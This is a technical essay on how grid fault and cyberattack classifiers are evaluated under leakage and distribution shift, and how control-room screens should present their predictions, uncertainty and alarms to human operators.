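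No model in the November 2026 study *Stop Early, Stay Simple* scored above 0.45, not even those that used all 128 measurements. The study used five labels: normal operation, a physical fault or maintenance, and three types of attack. Nine files were used for training, three for choosing settings and three for the final test. Random guessing in proportion to the class shares would score about 0.20, so the models had learned something, but far too little for use in a control room.

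Other studies of the same data report far higher scores. The five earlier studies that Islam and Shihavuddin checked scored 0.89 to 0.94, and all drew training and test rows from every file. Razani and Alirezapouri (2026), in *PTMTD*, report 0.986 with 37 labels. Their neural network reads windows of 20 consecutive rows, each starting one row after the previous window. They used 80% of the windows for training and 20% for testing. If they assigned the windows at random, about 96% of the test windows would share 19 of their 20 rows with a training window.

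| Study | Number of labels | Test cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razani and Alirezapouri | 37 | 20% of overlapping windows | 0.986 |
| Islam and Shihavuddin | 2 | Random rows | 0.905 |
| Islam and Shihavuddin | 2 | Whole files | 0.594 |
| *Stop Early, Stay Simple* | 5 | Whole files | Below 0.45 |

Only the two middle rows differ in the split alone. The studies in the top and bottom rows used different labels and models, so the gap between them does not measure leakage. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* suggests that its scores may also be low because the data-injection attacks were designed to imitate real faults, but it does not separate how much each factor contributed. Its test may still have been too easy in one respect, because all 15 files contain the same 37 scenarios and the classifier never faced a new one.

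Leakage is more serious in some datasets than in others. Islam and Shihavuddin found that holding out whole blocks of time lowered the score by about 0.05 on data from a laboratory gas pipeline, and by less than 0.03 on data from two simulated grids, where rows had no near-copies. An operator can't tell from a matrix which of these cases applies, so the developers have to state how they chose the test cases.

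*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* measures the effects of leakage and change over time separately, using a different grid-attack dataset. Macro-F1 was 0.96 when the researchers shuffled the data and 0.93 when they kept blocks of time together. It fell to an average of 0.88 when they trained on earlier data and tested on what came next, and to 0.80 when they tested on the last quarter of each recording. Change over time lowered the score more than leakage did, although each recording lasted only minutes. The true figure may be lower still, because the researchers had only one recording session for each class, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack. Its two most important inputs, the number and total size of network packets, might easily differ between sessions for reasons unrelated to an attack.

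### A different layout, a missing sensor

Even a test on separate recordings measures a classifier's performance only on the grid where engineers made those recordings. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, trained a small neural network to spot falsified measurements in one layout of a simulated grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Its F1 score was 0.75 in that layout and zero in the others, where it caught essentially no attacks. Training on as many as ten layouts raised its score on new ones only to about 0.5. More labelled attacks would be hard to get, because nobody has examples from a layout that has not yet occurred.

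The detector's performance depended mostly on its input. State estimation leaves a residual, the mismatch between the readings and the best-fitting state of the grid. Liu and colleagues generated their attacks with a neural network that imitates past readings but leaves out much of their random noise. The total residual was therefore about 8 for falsified readings and 41 for genuine ones in every layout, and a detector that used only this number kept an F1 score of 0.99. This result depends on how these particular attacks are made and on sensor errors being independent. When the errors were correlated, the score for a version of the detector that needs no attack examples fell from about 0.96 to 0.64.

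Other changes reduce accuracy less. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) examines classifiers that identify faults on three local networks, using three phasor measurement units on each. Accuracy was between 90% and 96.5% when conditions matched the training data. Training at low load and testing at high load lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and losing one measurement unit lowered it by 3 to 8 points. Losing two of the three units lowered it to between 68% and 80% on average. A company knows at once when a unit stops reporting, so it could warn operators without waiting for the classifier to make mistakes.

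New types of generation also change what a fault looks like. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) explains that small local sources of this kind feed a fault with currents of a different size and shape from those of traditional rotating generators. The MSU/ORNL data contain no inverter-based generation, so testing on them cannot show whether a classifier works on a grid that has such generation, however carefully developers split the files.

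An event type missing from the classifier's list of classes also lowers its accuracy. *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (2025) reports that, on phasor data, accuracy falls from 98.1% on five known event types to 81.9% when a sixth appears. If the six types were equally common, a classifier that stayed as accurate on the first five and misclassified every event of the sixth would score 81.8%. The fall is about what one would expect from the missing class alone, and better training on the first five types would barely reduce it.

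### 50%, 1.1% and 0.1%

Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for all these differences between the training data and the live data. A class-distribution panel may help reveal it, depending on which of three quantities the share on the chart represents.

The invented classifier catches 95% of disturbances and flags 1% of normal windows. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of each class, a chart of the training data would show 50% disturbances. On the live grid, disturbances occur in 0.1% of windows, but the classifier flags 1.1%, which is the figure a chart of live predictions would show. All three figures are correct, and the classifier is performing exactly as it did in the test.

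The difference between 50% and 1.1% reflects how the developers chose their training cases, so it is not a sign of a fault. The difference between 1.1% and 0.1% comes from false alarms. An operator who read the live chart as the true rate of disturbances would think they were eleven times as common as they are. Nobody can draw the third chart in real time, because it requires the true class of every window.

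### More disturbances or more mistakes?

The share of windows that raise an alarm is the denominator in Bayes' rule, which adds true and false alarms:

observed alarm share = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

For the invented classifier, this is 0.01094, or about 109 alarms in a day of 10,000 windows. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate turns the equation round:

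base rate = (observed alarm share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Putting in the classifier's figures gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the correct base rate. A company could apparently work out how many disturbances there were just by counting alarms.

The same calculation works for any number of classes. Write the classifier's error rates as a matrix C, with a column for each true class and a row for each predicted class, so that each column shows how the classifier labels cases of one true class. Then:

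predicted shares = C × real shares

real shares = C⁻¹ × predicted shares

Here C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, the matrix that undoes the effect of C. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this estimator for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) and proved that it approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. They credit earlier versions to a 1966 epidemiology paper and to Saerens and colleagues (2002), among others.

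Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January, it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If there are more cases but pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the formula can recover the real rate. They call this kind of change label shift, meaning that the classes become more or less common but each class still produces the same kind of data. A storm that brings more short circuits of the usual kind might fit this description fairly well.

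The method also needs training examples of every class that occurs and a classifier that can tell the classes apart. If the classifier flags "stealthy" attacks no more often than harmless windows, as one grid detector did, the two-class formula divides by zero.

Label shift assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a change in the sensors doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%, while the grid still has ten disturbances a day. The alarm share rises to 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.02093. An engineer who still uses the 1% false-alarm rate from the old test gets a base rate of (0.02093 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.0116, or about 1.2%, when the true rate is 0.1%. The engineer would conclude that there were 116 disturbances a day and that just over half of the alarms were real, when fewer than one in twenty would be.

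The table compares this case with four others. The alarm counts are averages.

| Situation | Real disturbances a day | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 10 | 95% | 1% | 109.4 | 9% | 0.5 |
| False alarms double | 10 | 95% | 2% | 209.3 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Many more disturbances | 116 | 95% | 1% | 209.0 | 53% | 5.8 |
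| More disturbances, poor detection | 50 | 20% | 1% | 109.5 | 9% | 40 |
| No detection | 10 | 0% | 1% | 99.9 | 0% | 10 |

The second and third rows look the same on a chart, but one requires checking the sensors and the classifier, while the other requires checking the grid.

In the fourth row, disturbances become five times as common but the classifier catches only a fifth of them, so the two changes cancel out and the chart looks the same as it did after the test. Checking every alarm would not reveal the problem either, because about 9% of them would still be real. The classifier would miss 40 disturbances a day, up from one every two days. Errors can cancel more simply when there are more than two classes. If the classifier labels twenty faults as attacks and twenty attacks as faults, every bar in the chart stays the same height.

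The last row shows a classifier that has stopped detecting real events, perhaps because of a broken data feed. The average falls only from 109 alarms a day to 100. If false alarms occur independently, chance alone would typically move the daily count by about ten in either direction, so one day's chart could not distinguish this failure from an ordinary quiet day.

The same random variation makes the base-rate formula imprecise even when its assumptions hold. On a day with 95 alarms, it would give a negative number of disturbances. The company would need about a month of data to estimate the daily average to within about two disturbances, and by then the grid might have changed again. The formula is also sensitive to small errors in the test figures. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would add about ten nonexistent disturbances to each day's estimate, making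 it double the real number.

### When the truth arrives late

To find out which row of the table applies, the company needs to know the true class, or ground truth, of at least some windows. It may come from a repair crew that finds a damaged insulator, from the records of protective equipment, or from a security investigation that takes weeks. Some windows never get a confirmed label.

Confirmed events are scarce even in research collections. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) considers a library of phasor measurements from only 30 real grid disturbances. Splitting them into five test groups leaves about six in each, too few to set an alarm threshold or calculate a reliable F1 score. Even a perfect result on all 30 would not establish much, because a classifier that misses one event in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching them all.

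Missing labels also leave a wide range of possible values for precision. Suppose the company has checked 700 of the 1,094 alarms from the last ten days and found 61 real disturbances. If none of the other 394 alarms were real, precision would be 5.6%, and if all of them were, it would be 41.6%. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) examines this gap between pessimistic and optimistic bounds and looks for ways to estimate how likely the values between them are. The 8.7% found among the checked alarms is a fair estimate if staff chose them at random, but it is probably too high if they started with the alarms that looked most serious.

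Missed disturbances are much harder to count, because nobody has a reason to investigate a window without an alarm. In ten days, the invented classifier would leave 98,906 windows unflagged, five of them with a real disturbance. Staff who checked these windows at random would have to go through nearly 20,000 to expect to find one. Other records of trouble, such as breaker operations or customer reports, are a better source, but they will not include every disturbance. A company can therefore learn the classifier's precision within weeks, but may never have a good estimate of its live detection rate.

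### What engineers can estimate without labels

Because labels arrive late, engineers have developed drift tests, which compare recent inputs or predictions with those from an earlier period and raise a warning if they differ. Such a test assumes that the earlier period was normal, and it cannot show by itself whether a difference is harmful. A change in load might trigger a warning but lower accuracy by only one or two points, whereas a new grid layout might make the classifier useless. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes earlier methods that try to identify harmful changes, but they need either true labels or several models whose predictions can be compared.

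Drift tests can also disagree. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) compares several on data from wireless networks. One test missed a real change that two others caught, yet on another dataset it was the only one to raise a warning. Two tests also reported a change in a dataset that had none. These results come from a different industry, but they give a grid company little reason to rely on a single test.

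Engineers can also treat a rise in alarms as a warning. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which uses data from a small water-treatment plant, sets a threshold that about one in a thousand normal ten-second windows should cross, or roughly one false alarm every three hours. It treats increasingly frequent crossings as evidence that normal operation has moved away from the data used to set the threshold. On a working grid, a run of real disturbances could also raise the count, so somebody would still have to check a sample of the alarms.

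Importance weighting is one way to estimate accuracy without new labels. It gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current data. If stormy periods used to make up 10% of the windows and now make up 30%, each old storm case counts three times as much. This method assumes that a given set of readings still indicates the same event, whereas the class-share formula assumes that a given event still produces the same readings. A failing voltage sensor can break both assumptions.

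*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most work on distribution shift makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and examines cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. A storm can change both on a grid by causing more faults and damaging the instruments that measure them. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reviews the statistical methods and notes that none removes the need for some assumption about the source of the change.

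Estimates of a classifier's performance can be far off even when researchers choose the changes to the data themselves. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares estimates of detection rate and precision on altered versions of a standard set of photographs. Estimates from the classifier's unadjusted scores were off by about 40 percentage points on average, and those from the best methods by 8.5. An error of 8.5 points would make the estimate almost useless for a classifier with a precision of 8.7%.

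*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method whose estimates of the error rate mostly stayed within 0.1 (ten percentage points) of the true rate as the mix of predicted classes changed. It did this by using the class shares in the training data as its reference rather than the detector's own predictions. That may suit radar, but the training data would be a very poor reference for a grid classifier trained on 50% disturbances when the true share on the grid is 0.1%. Estimates like these could help engineers decide when to check the classifier, but they are too uncertain to show operators as its current precision.

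### What a dated panel would state

An honest panel would keep the test results apart from the live record and put a date on both. For the invented classifier, it might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | 14 March, on recordings kept out of training: caught 950 of 1,000 disturbances and flagged 10 of 1,000 normal windows |
| Changes since the test | Two lines out of service; one measurement unit not reporting |
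| Alarms in the last ten days | 1,094 |
| Confirmed outcomes | 700 alarms checked, 61 real; 394 still unchecked |
| Missed disturbances | 3 found in other records; total unknown |

If the panel also has a class-distribution chart, the chart's title should make clear that it shows the classifier's labels, not what happened on the grid. Daily counts with their usual range, here about 90 to 130 alarms, would be more useful than a pie chart. When false alarms double, the alarm slice of the pie grows only from 1.1% to 2.1%, which is easy to overlook, while the daily count rises from 109 to 209.

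The company would also need to keep old results so that engineers could see when the errors began to change. Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues (2019) note that the standard confusion matrix does not suit analysis over time. Their tool, *ConfusionFlow*, shows how each type of error changes over successive rounds of training. It is for model developers, but a company could plot the same types of error month by month once it had enough confirmed outcomes.

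The panel would have to leave some entries without a figure. For example, if the grid is in a layout that the developers never tested, the panel should show the detection rate as "not tested in this layout", even though the March test found 95%.

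## How should a screen show a live prediction and its uncertainty?

A dated record of past alarms helps an operator judge the classifier in general, but the operator must also decide how to respond to each new label, such as "fault, 62%". Before the label appears, software has usually averaged its score with neighbouring scores and checked the result against a threshold. These steps determine which short events reach the screen and how late they appear. They do not ensure that the classifier is right 62% of the time when it shows 62%, and people often use such figures poorly even when they are accurate.

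### From raw scores to a label

A neural network first produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number. Suppose the raw scores are 0 for normal, 1.42 for fault and 0.43 for attack. A function called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides by the total:

score for class k = e^(raw score of k) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The three powers are 1, 4.14 and 1.54, and dividing each by their sum gives scores of 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23. The division makes the scores add up to 1, like probabilities, but doesn't ensure that they match how often the events actually happen.

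Noise in the measurements can make the highest score jump between classes many times a second, so engineers average the scores over a short window. They may also set a confidence threshold, below which the software abstains, meaning it shows no label. The share of cases that get a label is called coverage.

Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, used both steps in a test at Georgia Tech. Their simulated instruments took 4,800 samples a second, or 80 per cycle of the 60 Hz current. To label a sample, the software averaged each class's score over the 80 samples centred on it, which meant waiting 8.3 milliseconds for the later half. It then showed the class with the highest average if that average was at least 0.6.

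Even a perfect classifier would miss short faults under this rule. Suppose it scores every fault sample 1 for "fault" and every normal sample 0. When a fault begins, the 80-sample window still holds mostly normal samples, and the average reaches 0.6 only when 48 samples come from the fault. That takes 10 milliseconds, so a shorter fault never gets a label. If the classifier scores fault samples 0.7 instead, it needs 69 of them, or about 14 milliseconds.

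A longer window hides longer bursts of wrong scores, but it also delays correct labels and hides longer real events. With a one-second window, the screen would take 0.6 seconds to show a fault even with a perfect classifier, and it would never show a fault that lasted 0.2 seconds. A lower threshold would let the screen show shorter faults, but it would also show more errors.

An operator can wait half a second but cannot read a label that disappears after a fifth of a second. The panel could keep each label, with its start time, until the operator acknowledges it. It would also have to group repeats into one entry, because operators handle flickering alarms badly. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites a 1984 observation by Zwaga and Veldkamp that operators tend to acknowledge oscillating alarms before finding their source.

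### Twelve models on a six-second stream

Abukhousa and colleagues simulated a small grid with solar panels and a battery, and trained twelve models on 22 seconds of voltages and currents. The 18 classes were normal operation, eleven kinds of fault and six kinds of attack. For the offline test they held back a fifth of the samples from the same recording, so many test samples probably had near-copies in the training data. They then ran the models on a separate six-second stream containing five events of about 0.2 seconds each.

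| Model | Offline accuracy | Coverage of the stream | Accuracy during events, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide neural network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Support vector machine | 99.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.9% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Random Forest | 99.9% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Extra Trees | 99.7% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.5% | 9.9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 18.5% | 0% | No answers |

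The wide network had the best combination of coverage and accuracy. Another neural network covered slightly more of the stream, 99.0%, but was right only 96.6% of the time during events. Extra Trees, which like Random Forest combines many decision trees, answered for about two-thirds of a second in every six seconds. Naive Bayes, which was much weaker offline, was also always right during events because it answered so rarely. The accuracy of a classifier that can abstain therefore means little without its coverage.

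The published coverage does not separate events from normal operation. Events took up only about one second, so even if Random Forest abstained through all of them, it must also have abstained for at least two of the five normal seconds. An operator would often have seen a blank panel when nothing was wrong.

Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that neural networks keep making predictions on a live stream, while ensembles, which combine many simpler models, tend to abstain. But gradient boosting, also an ensemble, had 95.7% coverage in their table. Part of the difference may come from using the same threshold for every model. Random Forest averages its score over its trees, and with 18 classes, the right class can score well above the others and still fall short of the 0.6 threshold. Choosing a separate threshold for each model might have raised Random Forest's coverage, but the study did not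 try this.

Five events are also too few to establish reliability, because a classifier that missed one event in five would still catch all five about a third of the time. The stream does show that models with the same offline accuracy can behave very differently. Three models that all scored 99.9% offline covered 48.7%, 95.7% and 98.8% of the stream.

A follow-up, *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026), tested eight neural networks on the same kind of simulated data. Without smoothing, the labels switched rapidly between classes. The one-cycle average and the 0.6 threshold made them much steadier. Over 100 runs of one five-event stream, average coverage ranged from 89.4% to 97.6%. Because every run used the same events, the repetition is better evidence of computing speed than of how the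 networks would handle new events.

The networks took 3 to 15 milliseconds on average to identify an event. The shortest time is less than the 8.3-millisecond wait for later samples, so it cannot include that wait. Computing took another 57 to 89 milliseconds. The total is at most about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for a screen but too slow for the automatic relays that disconnect a faulty line.

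The follow-up also included a fault for which the network had no class. The fault was a short circuit from one wire to the ground, a type the network had learned, but it happened outside the part of the grid covered in training. The network's confidence fell below 0.6, so it abstained, as an operator would want. This was only one event, though, and a threshold works only if the score falls, so the screen will still show "normal" if a classifier scores an unfamiliar event 0.95 for "normal".

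### When 90% means 0.9%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that predicts rain with 90% probability on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Engineers look for such gaps by sorting old predictions into groups with similar scores. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

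ECE = sum over groups of (share of all cases in the group) × |share correct − average score|

Developers can often reduce calibration error without retraining the classifier. One method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax step. Dividing the raw scores in the earlier example by 2 changes the final scores from 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23 to 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29. "Fault" still has the highest score, but it no longer passes a threshold of 0.6, so the software would abstain. For their rain model, Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from old scores to new ones. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

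Good calibration on test data can still mislead operators if real disturbances are much rarer on the grid. Suppose half the test cases were disturbances, and 90% of those with a score of 0.9 were real. The score corresponds to odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. On a grid where one window in a thousand contains a disturbance, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1:

live odds = score odds × (live starting odds / test starting odds)

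live odds = 9 × (1/999) / (1/1) = 9/999, or about 1 to 111

The probability is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. This calculation assumes that disturbances and normal windows still look as they did in the test.

| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability when 1 window in 1,000 has a disturbance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

Developers could build this correction into the software, but they would have to reconsider the threshold. A corrected probability reaches 60% only when the original score is above 99.9%, so a threshold of 0.6 would silence nearly all alarms. A much lower threshold makes sense for rare and costly events. The screen would also need careful wording, since "disturbance, 0.9%" looks like nothing to worry about. "About 1 in 100, nine times the usual rate" gives the operator a reason to look without suggesting that a fault is likely.

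### What people do with a percentage

Calibrating the scores does not necessarily change how people use them. Nizri and colleagues asked 150 online workers how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and asked 175 others whether they would approve a loan. Calibration made no significant difference to the trust people reported, and their decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

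People's decisions followed the scores more closely when the researchers also adjusted the scores to offset people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the adjusted display shows 90% when the real probability is 80%. Reported trust still did not change. Following predictions more closely does not necessarily lead to more correct decisions, and control room designers would have to consider carefully whether to show operators a number they know is wrong.

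People can learn to correct a misleading score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer about which colour of dots was more numerous, together with a confidence score. The two colours were equally numerous, so the score was the only clue to whether the AI was "correct". People who saw overconfident scores judged the AI's correctness accurately 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. With underconfident scores, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. When high scores meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to use them well.

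Each person in that experiment completed 50 trials, learned the right answer after every one, and saw an AI that was right half the time. Operators often learn the right answer late or never. At a precision of 8.7%, they would also need to learn the outcomes of nearly 290 alarms to see 25 real ones. Practice on recorded events might give them the feedback that a normal shift lacks, if the recordings included a realistic share of false alarms.

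A displayed score can also affect how sure operators are of their own judgement. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect. An operator's certainty after reading "attack, 97%" may therefore come partly from the score itself, which makes that certainty a weak second check.

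Studies report that showing an AI's confidence has mixed effects on decisions. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a breast-cancer study, found that low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and made people take longer to make a diagnosis. High confidence slightly raised trust but slightly lowered performance, probably because people relied too much on the AI. In question answering, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

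People who see an AI's label without a score can also be less accurate than the AI itself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. Explanations then made them more confident without making them more accurate. People who were more confident beforehand were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted their own. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

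*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 300 online participants, reports that badly calibrated AI output can improve people's own calibration. That would be an argument for displaying such output in training exercises, but during a shift the operator still needs to know how reliable the classifier is.

### Alarms and warnings

The screen can show two or more grades of alarm instead of a percentage. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed these likelihood alarms in 1988, but tested them on only four people. Bustamante and Bliss later found that people using them responded to more of the true alarms and fewer of the false ones, especially when they were busy.

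In a larger experiment, described in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey put 60 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Participants had to order supplies while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. Half of them got 68 alarms of a single kind, 43% of which were right. The others got the same 68 alerts split into 16 red alarms, 88% of which were right, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of which were right.

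When people could not check the alerts, those with single alarms acted on about 70% of them. Those with graded alerts acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When people could check a container, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but those with graded alerts spent less time checking and so did better at ordering supplies. They also reported more trust in the system. Checking took one click and gave a certain answer, which is rarely possible on a grid.

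Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested one, two and three grades of alert on 44 students. More grades led to fewer wrong decisions, but only because the students made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed about as many faulty containers as with fewer grades. With three grades, they acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow warnings, although about six of the yellow warnings were for containers that were faulty.

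These participants in effect treated the three grades as one alarm with a stricter threshold. When the same laboratory later tested such an alarm on its own, people missed fewer faults than with any of the graded systems. The alarm itself missed more faults, but people acted on nearly every alarm. So the advantage of grading may come mostly from making the top alarm believable.

The invented grid classifier raises about 109 alarms a day. A second, stricter threshold with 80% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would split them into about 18 "alarms" and 91 "warnings". About 44% of the alarms would be real, but fewer than 2% of the warnings would be. Operators would probably come to ignore the warnings, including the one or two real disturbances among them each day. It might be better to list the warnings for someone to review, without a colour or sound.

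### "Fault or attack"

When two classes have similar scores, the screen could show both. Conformal prediction, which Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, is a way to choose which classes to include. Developers take old cases that the classifier did not train on and, for each one, subtract the score it gave the true class from 1. A high result means the classifier did badly on that case. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, they sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If it is 0.80, the set for a new case includes every class with a score above 0.20. Scores of 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23 would therefore give "fault or attack".

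On average, at least 90% of such sets will contain the true class, as long as the new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. Researchers call this share "coverage", a term also used for the share of cases that get an answer. On a grid where 99.9% of windows are normal, a program that always showed "normal" would meet the 90% target and miss every disturbance. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but they need enough examples of attacks. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) found that a method designed for rare classes improved the worst results while making the best slightly worse, but it used simulated decision makers instead of people.

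Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal prediction sets with people who identified objects, emotions in online comments, and types of names. One group always saw the classifier's top three answers. Another saw conformal sets, which contained the right answer about as often but varied in size, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. The second group was more accurate in all three tasks. Both groups had alternatives to choose from, so the benefit probably came from seeing, through the size of the set, when the classifier was unsure. The sets did not always make people faster than they were without help.

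Prediction sets did not always perform best in a larger experiment by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 599 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 categories. Twelve of the images had heavy blur, snow or other distortions that were absent from the classifier's training data.

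| What people saw | Accuracy on all images | Hard distorted images, smaller sets | Hard distorted images, larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 41% | 24% | 52% |
| One label with its score | 63% | 17% | 41% |
| Ten labels with scores | 64% | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 66% | 45% | 51% |

On easy distorted images, people who saw a single label were more accurate than those who saw a set of labels (90% against 80%). But on the hard distorted images, where the classifier's top answer was almost always wrong, people who saw a single label did worse than those who saw no prediction. People who saw sets avoided this drop, although even the "smaller" sets averaged 30 labels. The set contained the right label for nine in ten of these hard images, but people chose it only about half the time.

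People's opinions of the displays did not reliably reflect how much the displays helped them. Zhang and colleagues' participants said they would pay nearly the same amount for each kind of help, from $1.70 to $1.84. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) found that people trusted prediction sets more than single labels and considered them more useful, but were not significantly more accurate with them. The study had only 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference in accuracy.

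*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that prediction sets usually improved people's accuracy, but by different amounts for different groups in the data. Making the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group widened these differences. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more generally that a guarantee about the average set does not determine how a person should act on a particular one.

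A grid classifier with three classes avoids the problem of long lists. An operator can read "fault or attack" easily and act on it by involving the security team before assuming that a repair crew is enough. None of these experiments tested such a short list on operators, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

### A blank that does not look like "normal"

For now, the most defensible alarm would have a fairly strict threshold, name the classes that remain possible, and show how similar alarms turned out, for example "8 of the last 18 were real". Operators could open the raw score if they wanted it. The panel also has to show when the classifier has no answer, because if the last label stays on display, an operator may read "normal" during a fault.

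A screen may show "unknown" for several reasons, which call for different responses. The classifier may be undecided between two known classes, an instrument may have stopped reporting, or the event may be unlike anything in the training data. Software can easily detect the first two and name them on the screen. The third is harder to detect because a classifier can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that withholding a bad label can help people, but the group without predictions saw none at any point in the experiment. The results therefore do not show how people react when a classifier that usually gives a label shows "unknown" instead.

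Each "unknown" also takes up the operator's time. At the wide network's coverage of 98.8%, the classifier in the invented control room would give no answer for about 120 of its 10,000 windows a day, which is more than the number of alarms. The rate might be lower on a quiet grid, since the six-second stream was crowded with events. Abukhousa and colleagues propose flagging an event as "unclassified" only if the abstention lasts. Operators would then not see most of the brief gaps, but an unfamiliar event would have to last longer before it appeared on the screen.

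## Why do operators accept wrong advice and ignore correct alarms?

Operators have to decide whether to believe a screen's labels, even when the labels are carefully worded. An operator might dismiss a real alarm after a morning of false ones, then an hour later overlook a fault because the classifier still shows "normal". Psychologists have mostly studied these two errors separately. Some study why people rely on an aid that is wrong (automation bias and complacency), and others study why people stop responding to one that is right (the "cry wolf" effect). Most of this research used simulated flights and process plants, often with students as the operators, and some came from air traffic control and hospitals. Little of it took place in grid control rooms.

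### Errors of omission and commission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for relying on an aid's advice instead of thoroughly checking the other available information. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a line faults, but the classifier shows "normal" and nobody on shift notices. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, operators send a repair crew to a healthy line because the panel shows "fault".

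People also miss events when they have no aid, so a missed event does not prove that automation caused it. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared students with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told the students that the monitor could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

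Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nine of 39 students followed all six, and one followed none.

Even so, the monitor raised the overall score. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They handled about 11 more events correctly among the 88 where the monitor was right, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it failed. A company that compared only the totals would conclude that the monitor worked, although it had made people much worse at noticing the events it missed.

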